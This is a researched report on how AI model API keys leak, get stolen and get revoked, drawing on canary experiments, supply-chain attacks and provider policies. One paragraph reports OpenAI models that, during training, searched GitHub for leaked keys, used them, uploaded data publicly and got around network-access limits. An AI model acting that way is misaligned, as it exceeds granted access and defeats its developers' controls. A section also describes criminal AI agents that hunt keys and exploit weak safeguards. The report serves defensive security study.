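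Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on December 2 and asked for the full list of keys. By December 12, it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. It was still working on the underlying cause in early February 2026, shortly before the 90-day deadline after which the researchers were free to publish. Google has since moved to replace its key system.

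The 2,863 keys are therefore a count from one moment, and many of them probably stopped giving access to Gemini within weeks. More importantly for anyone counting keys, the number of exposed model keys can rise without a new leak when a provider adds a model to an existing service. The 33,343 live Google API keys that Truffle Security later found on GitHub might include many that give access to Gemini or very few.

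These keys undermined access restrictions less than one might expect from their number. They opened models that Google already sold to the public, so most thieves could have bought the same access. A thief could still spend the owner's money, read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or use Gemini from a country where Google doesn't offer it.

### Keys stolen from developers' machines

Thieves can also collect keys that nobody has published, for example by tampering with a package, which is ready-made code that developers install in their own programs. A popular package can carry malicious code to thousands of machines in a few hours, and developers' machines hold many keys.

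In November 2025, malware known as Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It searched each infected machine for secrets and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian analyzed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, nearly five per machine. At least 3,760 of them were live, or about one for every two machines.

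These were secrets of every kind. If about 5% of the live ones were OpenAI keys, as on Gitee, the thieves got around 190 working OpenAI keys from a single attack, about as many as Demir and colleagues found on 10 million websites. The 5% figure could be badly wrong for this group of developers, but the comparison gives some idea of how many keys bulk theft can yield.

### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

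An AI gateway is software that holds keys for several model providers and passes requests on to them. A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can give its staff access to the gateway and keep the providers' keys in one place. The gateway can also set budgets and log requests, but anyone who breaks into it can take all the keys at once.

On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, through LiteLLM's own release system. The company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), starts with a leaked key nearly five months earlier.

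On May 27, someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the upload and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

On October 10, 136 days later, the attacker used it. The internal system held a GitHub login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, with no limits on what the token could do. GitHub issues such tokens after the owner has passed a two-factor check, so the attacker didn't have to pass one. With the owner's permissions, the attacker took login tokens from two engineers and credentials for several other internal systems. Wang writes that the attacker's activity on those systems showed that the main target was tokens for running AI models.

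LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office before it published a new version. That week it had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

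The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00. At 13:23 it blocked the version on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and by 14:20 it had removed the last ready-made container images. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) warned the same day that the malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that it also took the provider keys from the gateway's own database. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

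The number of victims is uncertain. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. Downloads are a poor measure of how many users were hit, because many companies have automated systems that download packages again each time they build a program, so one company can account for many downloads. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

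There is better evidence that the attackers got some working credentials and wanted them for AI. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, they were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz said the activity matched LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run a language model at the victim's expense.

Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM's package in March of that year. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March attack may have stolen credentials from more than 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build systems. By those figures, each organization had dozens of affected build systems on average, which is another reason not to count each download as a separate victim.

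An infection can yield little. In March, Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications, audited more than 50 repositories and found that two automated processes had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. Both exposed only credentials used for tests, according to the company's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

A separate SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM let attackers directly target any vulnerable gateway they could reach, without a password or a tampered package. They began exploiting it within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

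### Companies that store other people's keys

Other products besides gateways also need customers' model keys to work. Testing services call models to grade other models' answers, and hosting companies run programs that call models. In the second half of October 2026, thieves gained access to model keys at three more such companies.

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on Comet's disclosure to describe how an intruder got into several of the company's internal test workspaces between October 24 and 26. The workspaces were on Opik, Comet's platform for testing AI applications. The intruder got in with an API key from an inactive user account that had no administrator rights, then used a flaw in the settings that connect Opik to model providers to obtain 29 of Comet's own OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Comet revoked the keys and fixed the flaw. It says, based on a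 review of its access logs, that the intruder didn't reach any customer's keys.

Comet learned of the break-in from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. A provider's monitoring can evidently detect a key theft that the owner hasn't noticed, at least when the activity is unusual enough. Comet gave an exact count of the model keys it lost, whereas most companies in its position give a percentage of users or no figure.

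OpenCode, which makes a popular coding agent, also runs Console, a service that stores a team's provider keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. On October 16 someone got into an old system that the company was about to shut down, and provider keys saved there may have leaked. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). The article also gives the chief executive's claim of about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole, but the 1.4% doesn't apply to that number, because Console is a separate service and the breach didn't affect the coding agent.

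OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes a large number of requests. If OpenCode is right, the thieves wanted the keys for a use that providers try to prevent, not only for free computing time.

The third company was Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications. On October 30 it told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all the settings stored with their programs, where developers usually keep keys. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), customers had already reported unauthorized use of their AI keys. Northflank hadn't said how many customers were affected.

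Braintrust, which competes with Comet in testing AI applications, had a similar breach in May 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reported that hackers got into one of Braintrust's AWS accounts and compromised AI provider keys that customers had stored with the company.

### Whose keys each source yields

Public GitHub is the most likely place to find hobbyists' keys. Anyone can upload a weekend project there, and the big scans count a student's key the same as a bank's. Companies' keys also appear there, sometimes in employees' personal projects, as Wiz found at leading AI firms.

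Most keys exposed on websites belong to organizations, many of them probably small. Among the sites where Demir and colleagues found working credentials, business services were the largest category, at 17%, followed by online shops at 8%. Exposures were more common on less popular sites, though one of the OpenAI keys was on one of the 5,000 most popular sites. The Google keys came from a similar mix of organizations, including some very large companies.

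Attacks on packages reach both hobbyists and companies, because they install the same code. The keys in a stolen gateway database, however, usually belong to a company or a team, because a hobbyist with one key has little use for software that manages many. The same is true of a service like Console, which exists for teams to share keys. At Comet, the stolen keys belonged to a company whose business is working with AI models.

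This difference affects how useful a key is to a thief. A key from an established company usually has much higher rate limits than a student's. Organizations are also more likely than hobbyists to have passed the checks for a restricted model. A few dozen keys from one company could therefore weaken access restrictions more than thousands of keys from abandoned GitHub projects. It is unclear whether this happened in the October thefts, because neither Poireault's account of OpenCode nor Brinsa's account of Comet mentions a key that opened a restricted model.

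## Measuring how quickly a leaked key is found and tried

A count of live keys doesn't show how many are tried or how soon, so researchers leak their own keys and wait for strangers to use them. Strangers tried keys leaked on GitHub within minutes, while a key in one website's code went untried for three days. Thieves who took a key from a web server usually tested it in under two minutes, and one did so in ten seconds. Nearly all of these experiments used AWS keys, so they are weaker evidence about keys from OpenAI or Anthropic.

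### How a canary experiment works

A canary credential is a fake or powerless key planted so that any attempt to use it raises an alert. Researchers usually plant AWS keys. Each key belongs to a real AWS account, so AWS recognizes it, but its permissions forbid almost everything. When a stranger sends a request with the key, AWS refuses it and records the time, the sender's IP address, the service requested and the software the sender claims to be using. Researchers count each request as a hit. A request that asks only which account the key belongs to can still succeed, which helps convince a thief that the key is real.

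A hit may come from a security company rather than a thief. Security companies also look for exposed keys and test them, as Truffle Security did with the keys it found on GitHub. Researchers try to separate the two groups by checking who owns the sender's internet address and what the sender does next. A thief is more likely to find out what else the key gives access to, since a security company can stop once it knows that the key works.

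Both clues can mislead. A thief can hide behind a VPN, which replaces the user's internet address with its own, and can make software identify itself as any other program. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr, describes a thief whose software posed as web crawlers that many website owners let in, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anyone who checked the address could easily see through the disguise, because the requests came from rented Google computers and xAI publishes the addresses its real crawler uses.

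### Copying, testing, listing and using

Reports of how fast thieves "use" a leaked key often merge four events:

- Copying: a stranger's software reads the page or file that contains the key.
- Testing: someone sends a request to see whether the provider accepts the key.
- Listing: someone asks which AI models the key can reach.
- Real work: someone sends prompts to a model and gets answers back.

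Most experiments show only that someone tried to use a model with a leaked key, because the permissions on a canary key block actual use. To observe actual use, researchers have to leave the models enabled. The security company Permiso ran a decoy with the models enabled, and thieves used it to run sexual role-play chatbots, according to SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*.

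A researcher who posts a key on GitHub can't see when someone copies it, so they have to measure the delay before it is tried from the time of posting. On a decoy web server, the researcher can log each visitor and measure from when one of them takes the key. Results of 17 minutes on GitHub and ten seconds on a web server may be consistent, because the 17 minutes include the time it took to find the key.

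### Keys posted on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit

Pack (2024) posted a canary key on GitHub under a name that any researcher would recognize as a test. He described the results in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, a guest diary for the SANS Internet Storm Center. Alerts began within minutes, and soon there were so many that he turned them off. Almost all the attempts to use the key came from one company. The experiment is good evidence that automated scanners find a new key on GitHub quickly, but it doesn't show how quickly thieves find one.

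Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a larger test by Entro, a company that sells monitoring for machine credentials. Entro's researchers created working AWS keys with limited permissions, then leaked them on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Reddit forums for developers. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and the fastest came after nine.

Those figures come from keys in only a few AWS environments, and Cabra gives one average for all three sites. The article's chart of times by place uses data from another company, Cybenari. Much of the 17 minutes may be unrelated to finding the key. Meli and colleagues found that GitHub's search showed new uploads almost at once, so the delay could have come from thieves' software checking GitHub only every so often or working through a backlog.

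Entro's test is more useful for showing what the visitors did next. One checked how much the account had been spending, probably to judge what it was worth. Another made nine requests about which AI models were available, and AWS answered them. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, but the permissions blocked them all. Entro never saw the usual request to identify the account a key belongs to. Cabra suggests that thieves avoid it because defenders watch for it. If so, some thieves test a key by listing the available models instead, and a defender who watches only for the usual request would miss them.

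Cabra also concludes that some visitors were people working by hand, because their requests seemed to come from the Firefox browser. That is possible, but the browser label is weak evidence because requests can carry false labels, as those from the fake crawlers that hrbrmstr caught did.

### Keys left on websites and web servers

Pack planted a second canary in the code of a fairly busy online shop. Someone first tested it three days later, through a VPN, and nobody tried it again. Pack points out that a crawler could have copied the key much earlier without testing it. One key also isn't enough to establish a typical delay for websites.

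Keys also leak when a badly configured web server exposes private files. Programs often keep their settings, including keys, in a file on the same machine as the website, and such a server will send that file to anyone who requests it. Thieves use software that requests files with common names from one server after another. One such program requested 1,139 different files from a decoy in 19 seconds, according to CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026).

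CyberDesserts ran that decoy for five days in May 2026 and made it look like part of an AI system. It planted six canary AWS keys, but only two raised an alert. The keys in less common places raised none, so scanning for the usual file names evidently misses some exposed keys.

The first theft that led to someone using a key came on the second day, after the thief had taken roughly a day to find the server. Another machine with a neighboring internet address tried the key between 28 and 48 seconds later.

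CyberDesserts matched six thefts to a first use within 105 seconds of the theft, and in four of them the delay was under 90 seconds. In a seventh, the delay was 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief's software queued new keys.

These figures depend on matching each use of a key to a theft, and some of the matches are uncertain. Only two keys raised alerts, so several of the seven thieves must have taken the same key. In some cases, the machine that used the key had never visited the decoy, so CyberDesserts relied on timing to decide which theft led to the use. The key could have come from an earlier thief, in which case the real delay was longer. The most certain result is from a machine that took a key and used it 74 seconds later.

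The times also leave out anyone who copied a key but never tried it. Requests for the most popular file came from 33 internet addresses, several times the number of thefts that CyberDesserts matched to a use of a key.

The thieves may not have been interested in AI, even though the decoy looked like an AI system. The machine that took 74 seconds spent the next six minutes checking whether its key gave access to file storage, email and text messaging. Criminals can make money from all three by stealing data or sending spam. CyberDesserts doesn't report any attempt to run a model with a stolen key.

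Shutting down the decoy didn't end the attempts. At least 17 hours later, machines on another network were still trying one of the keys.

### The ten-second test

The decoy servers that hrbrmstr runs with Glenn Thorpe avoid the matching problem by issuing newly created keys at each theft. On August 29, 2026, one of them gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Ten seconds later, the same machine began trying to run a model on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from Amazon, Anthropic and other companies. AWS refused all 19 attempts.

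On September 3 a machine in Brussels took a key and tried the same model ten seconds later, the same delay as before. AWS refused that request too. The decoys' logs have no record of this machine, so the second timing comes from the records of the service that issues the canaries. The identical delays still suggest an automatic process.

The thief tested the keys by trying to run a model, without checking which account they belonged to or which models they could reach. A successful attempt would have shown both that the key worked and that it was worth something to people who want free access to AI.

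The model was Nova Micro, the smallest and cheapest of Amazon's Nova models. hrbrmstr notes that nobody chooses it for its capability. The thief may have been checking the keys before selling them, looking for cheap computing time, or finding out what else the account allowed. None of these motives is evidence that the thief wanted a restricted model, though someone who bought the keys might want one.

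A separate thief took keys from the same decoys and sent 34 requests in one second to AWS's email and text-messaging services. Even thieves who raided the same servers within a week of each other were not all interested in AI models.

A third group of decoys roughly shows how many visitors go on to use a key. Between May and July 2026, researchers left an MCP server open to the internet without a password. About 1,000 sources reached it, 24 exploited it, and 19 of those looked for credentials. Thieves later used three stolen keys on AWS, in two cases to call AI models, according to OffSeq, a site that collects threat reports. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and found one attacker who stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

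### How the place of exposure changes the delay

| Experiment | Where the key was | Clock starts | First attempt | Furthest step attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack | GitHub | Key posted | Within minutes | Testing |
| Pack | Code of an online shop | Key posted | 3 days | Testing |
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Key posted | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | Real work |
| CyberDesserts | Files on a web server | Key copied | About 30 to 105 seconds, and 37 minutes once | Testing, then checking other AWS services |
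| hrbrmstr | Files on a web server | Key copied | 10 seconds | Real work |

Keys leaked in some places are tried sooner than keys leaked in others, mostly because they take less time to find. GitHub makes new uploads searchable in one place, so one program can watch a large share of them. There is no central list of changes to all websites, so a thief has to check each site for keys. A thief who uses a malicious software package doesn't have to search, because the malware sends the keys to them.

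Attackers are also finding new servers faster. AWS runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot and records how long attackers take to find a new one. For attacks on flaws in AI software, the median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest took 87 seconds (林, *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, 2026). Those attackers weren't necessarily looking for keys, but anyone who can find a new server that quickly can also request its files, which might contain keys.

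How quickly a leaked key is tried also depends on its type. LiteLLM's leaked master key, which opened an internal system, went unused for 136 days. A scanner that finds an AWS key can test it on AWS, but a thief who finds a key to a private system may not know where to use it.

### Why there are no timings for OpenAI or Anthropic keys

AWS keys suit these experiments because their owner can forbid nearly every action and still get a record of each refused request. A key from a model company is harder to use as bait. If the key works, the researcher pays for whatever the thief does with it and may give the thief access to a capable model. The researcher could plant a key that doesn't work, but would then probably need the provider's help to learn that anyone tried it.

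No published experiment seems to have measured how quickly leaked keys issued directly by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are found and tried. The closest evidence comes from a University of California, Santa Barbara, study of routers, which are services that pass requests on to AI models. Rankiteo, a site that summarizes security incidents, mentions an exposed OpenAI key that was used to generate 100 million tokens. That figure shows large-scale use, but not how soon after the exposure it began.

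The AWS results probably apply in part to AI model keys. The software that hrbrmstr caught was also looking for OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the places where popular AI coding tools store them. It would have copied such a key in the same visit, and testing one takes a single request. Thieves, at least those using similar software, are therefore likely to test a model key within seconds or minutes of copying it.

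Finding a model key on GitHub should take about as long as finding an AWS key, since OpenAI and Anthropic keys are just as easy to recognize. How often a thief gets a working key is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast the provider disables it. Thieves might also prefer to store model keys and sell them in bulk, in which case the first real use could come days after a thief tests the key.

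Timings for AWS keys are a particularly poor guide to how quickly a leaked key to a restricted model would be found and tried. The canary keys belonged to accounts with no special access, and no experiment has tested whether a thief would recognize such a key or treat it differently.

### AI agents that look for keys

Until recently, the software that searched for keys followed a fixed list of steps. Criminals now also use AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. The best view of these agents comes from Amazon's MadPot decoys. Moses reported on the AWS security blog that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, AI agents sent MadPot requests that contained their working memory. The agents were running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission).

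A language model doesn't remember earlier requests, so an agent has to send its notes along with each new one. The agents may have mistaken Amazon's decoys for AI services and so sent them the notes. Either way, Amazon obtained a record of what the attackers were trying to do, which canaries don't provide.

The attackers were trying to steal model keys to power their own agents, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*. A stolen key could therefore power the search for more keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* explains that the agents attacked internet-facing AI applications, including LiteLLM gateways, to get the provider keys inside them. The agents also searched GitHub and the main public JavaScript and Python package registries, according to TechnoEdge's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026).

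TechnoEdge also reports that the attackers tried to fake an identity check and failed. This suggests why attackers would want a key from an already verified account, although one failure doesn't show that identity checks are hard to beat.

The decoys recorded only attempts, so the number of working keys these agents obtained is unknown. The agents also don't need a frontier model to search for keys. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to Claude, GPT or many others, but the attackers' installations mostly used Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. The FBI attributes this partly to the models' lack of visible safeguards when someone describes the task as penetration testing. A provider would therefore not stop these searches by cutting off every stolen key to its own models.

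The developer of ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing, took it off GitHub on October 8, but copies kept spreading. In early November, the FBI reported more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. A month later, researchers had found 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so they may have counted some installations twice, and some users may be legitimate testers. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reported that attackers have also used AntiFox, another such tool, to search for credentials in AWS accounts.

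AI agents don't seem to test keys much faster than older software does. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in another MadPot experiment, which AWS described on December 3, an agent found decoy cloud credentials and tested them within ten seconds. The script that hrbrmstr caught was as quick, with no sign that a language model was directing it.

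The agent's advantage was in what it did afterwards. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, mapping the account's storage and users and setting up ways to get back in. 林 reported that it also tried to obtain API keys for Bedrock and, when one way of moving data failed, switched to another. A person or a fixed script might have needed much longer to discover that an ordinary-looking cloud key could lead to AI models. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the common signs of an attack by AI agents.

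Some AI models have looked for leaked keys without a criminal directing them. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers want. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reported that the behavior included using leaked keys, uploading data publicly and getting around limits on network access. If one of these models had tried a researcher's canary key, the researcher could easily have counted the attempt as a criminal's.

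## Finding out whether the provider revokes the key in time

A leaked key is useless to a thief if the provider disables it before the thief tries it. This can happen automatically for keys leaked on public GitHub, because GitHub reports OpenAI and Anthropic keys to the company that issued them, which then disables them. Keys that leak elsewhere usually keep working until a person notices the leak and acts, which can take months.

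### What GitHub does with a leaked key

GitHub scans every public repository for secrets without charge. A leaked key can go through four steps:

1. A developer pushes (uploads) some commits. GitHub checks them for keys first and refuses the upload if it finds one. This is called push protection.
2. If the key gets through, GitHub compares the published commits with its patterns. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 of them.
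3. If the company that issued the key belongs to GitHub's partner program, GitHub sends the key to that company. For other keys, GitHub alerts only the repository's owner.
4. The issuer disables the key, or only warns its customer.

Blocking a push that contains a key works better than revoking the key afterward, however quickly, because the key never becomes public. GitHub let all its users switch on push protection in August 2023 and began making it the default for public repositories in February 2024, according to GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). In the first eight weeks of 2024, it had found more than 1 million leaked secrets in public repositories. After the change, GitGuardian still counted over 28 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, though its count includes passwords, which are much harder to recognize than keys.

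Keys get past push protection for two main reasons. First, a developer can override the block. GitHub then alerts the repository's owner, who in a one-person project is the same developer. Second, GitHub blocks only the newest versions of each provider's keys, because older ones are easier to confuse with harmless strings and a false match would interrupt someone's work needlessly.

The third step matters most for speed. An issuer can disable a key without waiting for its customer, but a repository's owner may not read the alert, know what to do about it, or own the key. When GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI key in a public commit on March 2, 2025, it automatically emailed the commit's author (GitGuardian, 2025), so xAI would learn of the leak only if that person passed the warning on.

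GitHub has since given large customers a way around this problem. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* describes a list of leaks in public repositories that GitHub can tie to a company through its staff's accounts or email addresses. The list lets a company find a key in an employee's personal project even if the employee never mentions it.

GitHub's partner program doesn't require issuers to disable reported keys. GitHub says that SendGrid, which sends email for other companies, suspends some reported credentials and passes others to its fraud team for manual review. According to GitHub's notice about MaxMind, that company only emails the customer. If a scan finds a MaxMind key still working months after GitHub reported it, that doesn't mean GitHub's process failed.

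When OpenAI joined in June 2021 and Anthropic in August 2024, GitHub said that each would revoke reported keys and notify the owners. It said that OpenAI would do this automatically and that the whole process took "just a few seconds". GitHub made that claim on the day OpenAI and two other companies joined. The claim describes how the process should work, and GitHub published no measurements of how long it takes in practice.

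### How the model providers compare

The table combines GitHub's pattern list with its announcements from 2021 to 2026. A dash marks a point that these sources don't settle.

| Provider | Who hears from GitHub | Does push protection cover the key? | What happens to a leaked key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI, since June 2021 | Probably | OpenAI disables it and tells the owner |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, since August 2024 | Yes | Anthropic revokes it and tells the owner |
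| Google (Gemini) | Repository owner, as of September 2025 | Yes, for the newer "auth keys", by default since March 2026 | Google blocks leaked keys that its own systems detect |
| xAI | – | Yes, since August 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek | Repository owner, as of September 2025 | – | The owner has to act |
| Mistral | Repository owner, as of September 2025 | Yes, by default since August 2026 | The owner has to act |
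| OpenRouter | – | – | The owner can revoke it in the account settings |

GitHub blocks some types of key in every repository with scanning switched on, and others only for paying customers who choose to block them. GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) confirms that Mistral keys are in the first group, and GitHub has confirmed the same for Google's auth keys. *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (GitHub, 2025) says that push protection now covers xAI's key, but not which group the key is in. OpenAI's entry is "probably" because GitHub extends push protection to most keys it can tie to a particular company.

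Anthropic has the most complete confirmed coverage. GitHub reports five kinds of Anthropic credential to the company, including employees' personal keys and the admin keys that customers use to manage their accounts. GitHub can also recognize an ordinary Anthropic key encoded in Base64, a common way of representing data as text.

GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025) announced alerts to repository owners, but not reports to issuers, for leaked DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini keys. GitHub has since begun telling owners whether a leaked DeepSeek key still works, according to the DevOps.com article *GitHub Adds 37 New Secret Detectors in March*. This helps owners decide which alert to deal with first, but it doesn't disable the key. The article also reports that GitHub's scanning now works inside AI coding agents, where it could catch a key before the agent uploads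 it.

The gaps for DeepSeek matter little for access restrictions, because anyone can download its models. They matter more for OpenRouter, whose keys can open several companies' closed models. GitGuardian's *OpenRouter API Key* reports about 22 occurrences per million commits. At that rate, the 1.94 billion public commits of 2025 would contain roughly 44,000 occurrences, though some would be copies of the same key. OpenAI can't disable a key that OpenRouter issued, so its fast response to reports from GitHub protects its models only against leaks of OpenAI keys.

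OpenAI's membership of the program is also a reason to lower the earlier estimate of 28,000 live OpenAI keys on public GitHub, which was based on OpenAI's share of live credentials on Gitee. If OpenAI has been disabling the keys GitHub reports to it since 2021, its share on GitHub should be smaller, and the true number is more likely to be in the thousands. It is unlikely to be close to zero, because GitHub doesn't recognize every key. In August 2025, GitHub changed the pattern it uses to detect OpenAI keys so that it would catch more of them, so the old pattern must have missed some.

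### Google's auth keys

In 2026 Google began replacing the API keys used to access Gemini. The older kind, now called a standard key, identifies only the project to bill. Each new "auth key" (authorization key) belongs to a service account, an identity that a customer creates for a program instead of a person. The key has that account's permissions, so the customer can control more precisely what it can do. Auth keys work only with Gemini by default, and Google says it quickly blocks any leaked auth key that its systems detect.

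The change reduces what a thief can reach with a leaked key and how long the key works after Google finds the leak. But a thief who finds the key before Google does can use it as easily as a key issued before the change.

Google had already begun finding leaked keys and barring them from Gemini in December 2025, as Leon reported. It then carried out the replacement in stages. On May 7, 2026, Google blocked unrestricted keys that had been idle for a long time. From May 28, its developer website, AI Studio, created every new key as an auth key. On June 19, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted standard keys, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

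The June step closed the route that had given old Maps keys access to Gemini. It also makes Truffle Security's count of 33,343 live Google API keys on GitHub less alarming. The researchers tested those keys in July, when a standard key could access Gemini only if its owner had set restrictions that still allowed it. Most keys made for maps would have failed that test.

Google planned to reject all remaining standard keys in September, but it seems to have missed that deadline. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that the notice of the September cutoff was still in place on September 16 and had been removed by September 26. The log shows no new notice that standard keys had stopped working, which Google would have had good reason to add if it had removed the old one because the cutoff was complete.

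Google's release notes up to October 13 don't mention the cutoff either. That is weak evidence, because the notes also leave out the restrictions of May and June. Google had at least a plausible reason for delay. In a thread on its developer forum, users complained that the new keys didn't work with some of their tools, and staff asked them to report such problems.

The delay matters because a standard key keeps working for several minutes after its owner deletes it. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* describes ten trials for the security company Aikido. In each one, the researchers created a key, deleted it and kept sending three to five requests a second with it until Google had accepted none for several minutes. The keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion. The shortest time was nearly 8 minutes and the longest nearly 23.

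The delay occurs because the deletion doesn't reach all of Google's servers at once. A minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. A thief who keeps trying will eventually reach a server that still accepts the key, while the owner sees a message that the key can no longer be used. The delay could be longer than Leon measured, because he kept his request rate low to avoid burdening Google, which a thief has no reason to do.

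In the same tests, auth keys stopped working after about one minute and another type of Google credential after about five seconds, so Google can evidently revoke credentials quickly at its scale. Google closed Leon's report without a fix, apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system. Leon advises owners to assume that deleting a standard key takes 30 minutes and to watch for unexpected use during that time.

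Google's advice to owners adds to the delay. In its checklist, Google tells them to create a new key, switch their application to it and confirm that it works before disabling the leaked one. This keeps the application running, but the thief can still use the leaked key throughout the changeover.

### How AWS quarantines an exposed credential

When AWS learns that a customer's access key is public or compromised, it restricts the key instead of disabling it. It does this by attaching a quarantine policy, a list of forbidden actions, to the user the key belongs to. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, says that AWS does this automatically for keys found in scans. GitHub reports ordinary AWS access keys to AWS, so a key on public GitHub should trigger the quarantine.

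The quarantine covers Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. The current policy, from AWS (2024), blocks a thief with a quarantined key from five Bedrock actions, including sending a prompt to a model, submitting a batch of prompts, and signing up for access to a model that the customer hadn't yet enabled.

AWS added the Bedrock actions to the quarantine policy only in 2024, after thieves had begun using stolen credentials to run models. Sysdig, the security company that published Clark's article, had seen attackers use all five. Before that change, a thief could still run Claude on a leaked key at the owner's expense after AWS had quarantined it. The same could happen with any future AWS service that offers models, because the policy blocks only the actions it names.

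AWS designed the quarantine to limit fraud without shutting down what the customer already has running. But if the customer's own software uses the exposed key to call a model or read a stored file, those requests will fail too.

Quarantined keys can also distort counts of live keys. Scanners often test an AWS key with a harmless request that asks which account it belongs to, and the quarantine policy doesn't forbid that request. A scanner would report a quarantined key as live even though the key could no longer run a model. Published counts may include some of these keys but don't show how many.

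### The race as a formula

A thief can use a leaked key only if they try it before the provider revokes it. Suppose the thief first tries the key *a* minutes after the leak on average, and the revocation takes effect *T* minutes after the leak. *T* includes the time to find the key, report it, decide what to do, and spread the change across the provider's servers.

The simplest model treats both times as independent and exponentially distributed. This means that the event is equally likely in any given minute, however long the key has already been public. Uses then arrive at a rate of 1/*a* per minute and revocations at a rate of 1/*T*. The chance that a use comes first is its share of the combined rate:

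P(use comes first) = (1/a) / (1/a + 1/T) = T / (T + a)

The table applies this to the 17-minute average from Entro's test of leaked AWS keys and to the ten seconds one thief took after copying keys from a decoy server.

| Average time to revocation | First use after 17 minutes | First use after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1 minute | 6% | 86% |
| 16 minutes | 48% | 99% |
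| 1 hour | 78% | 99.7% |
| 1 day | 99% | Almost 100% |

If OpenAI really disables a key within seconds of its appearance on GitHub, a thief who takes 17 minutes will almost never use it in time. If the key stays active until its owner reacts a day later, the thief will almost always have used it by then. The 16-minute row is roughly the best case for the owner of a standard Google key. Even if the owner deletes the key the moment it leaks, a thief can still use it about half the time.

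The ten-second column is too favorable to the provider in one respect, because it assumes that the provider starts to respond at the moment of the theft. A provider usually cannot know that someone has copied a file from a customer's server.

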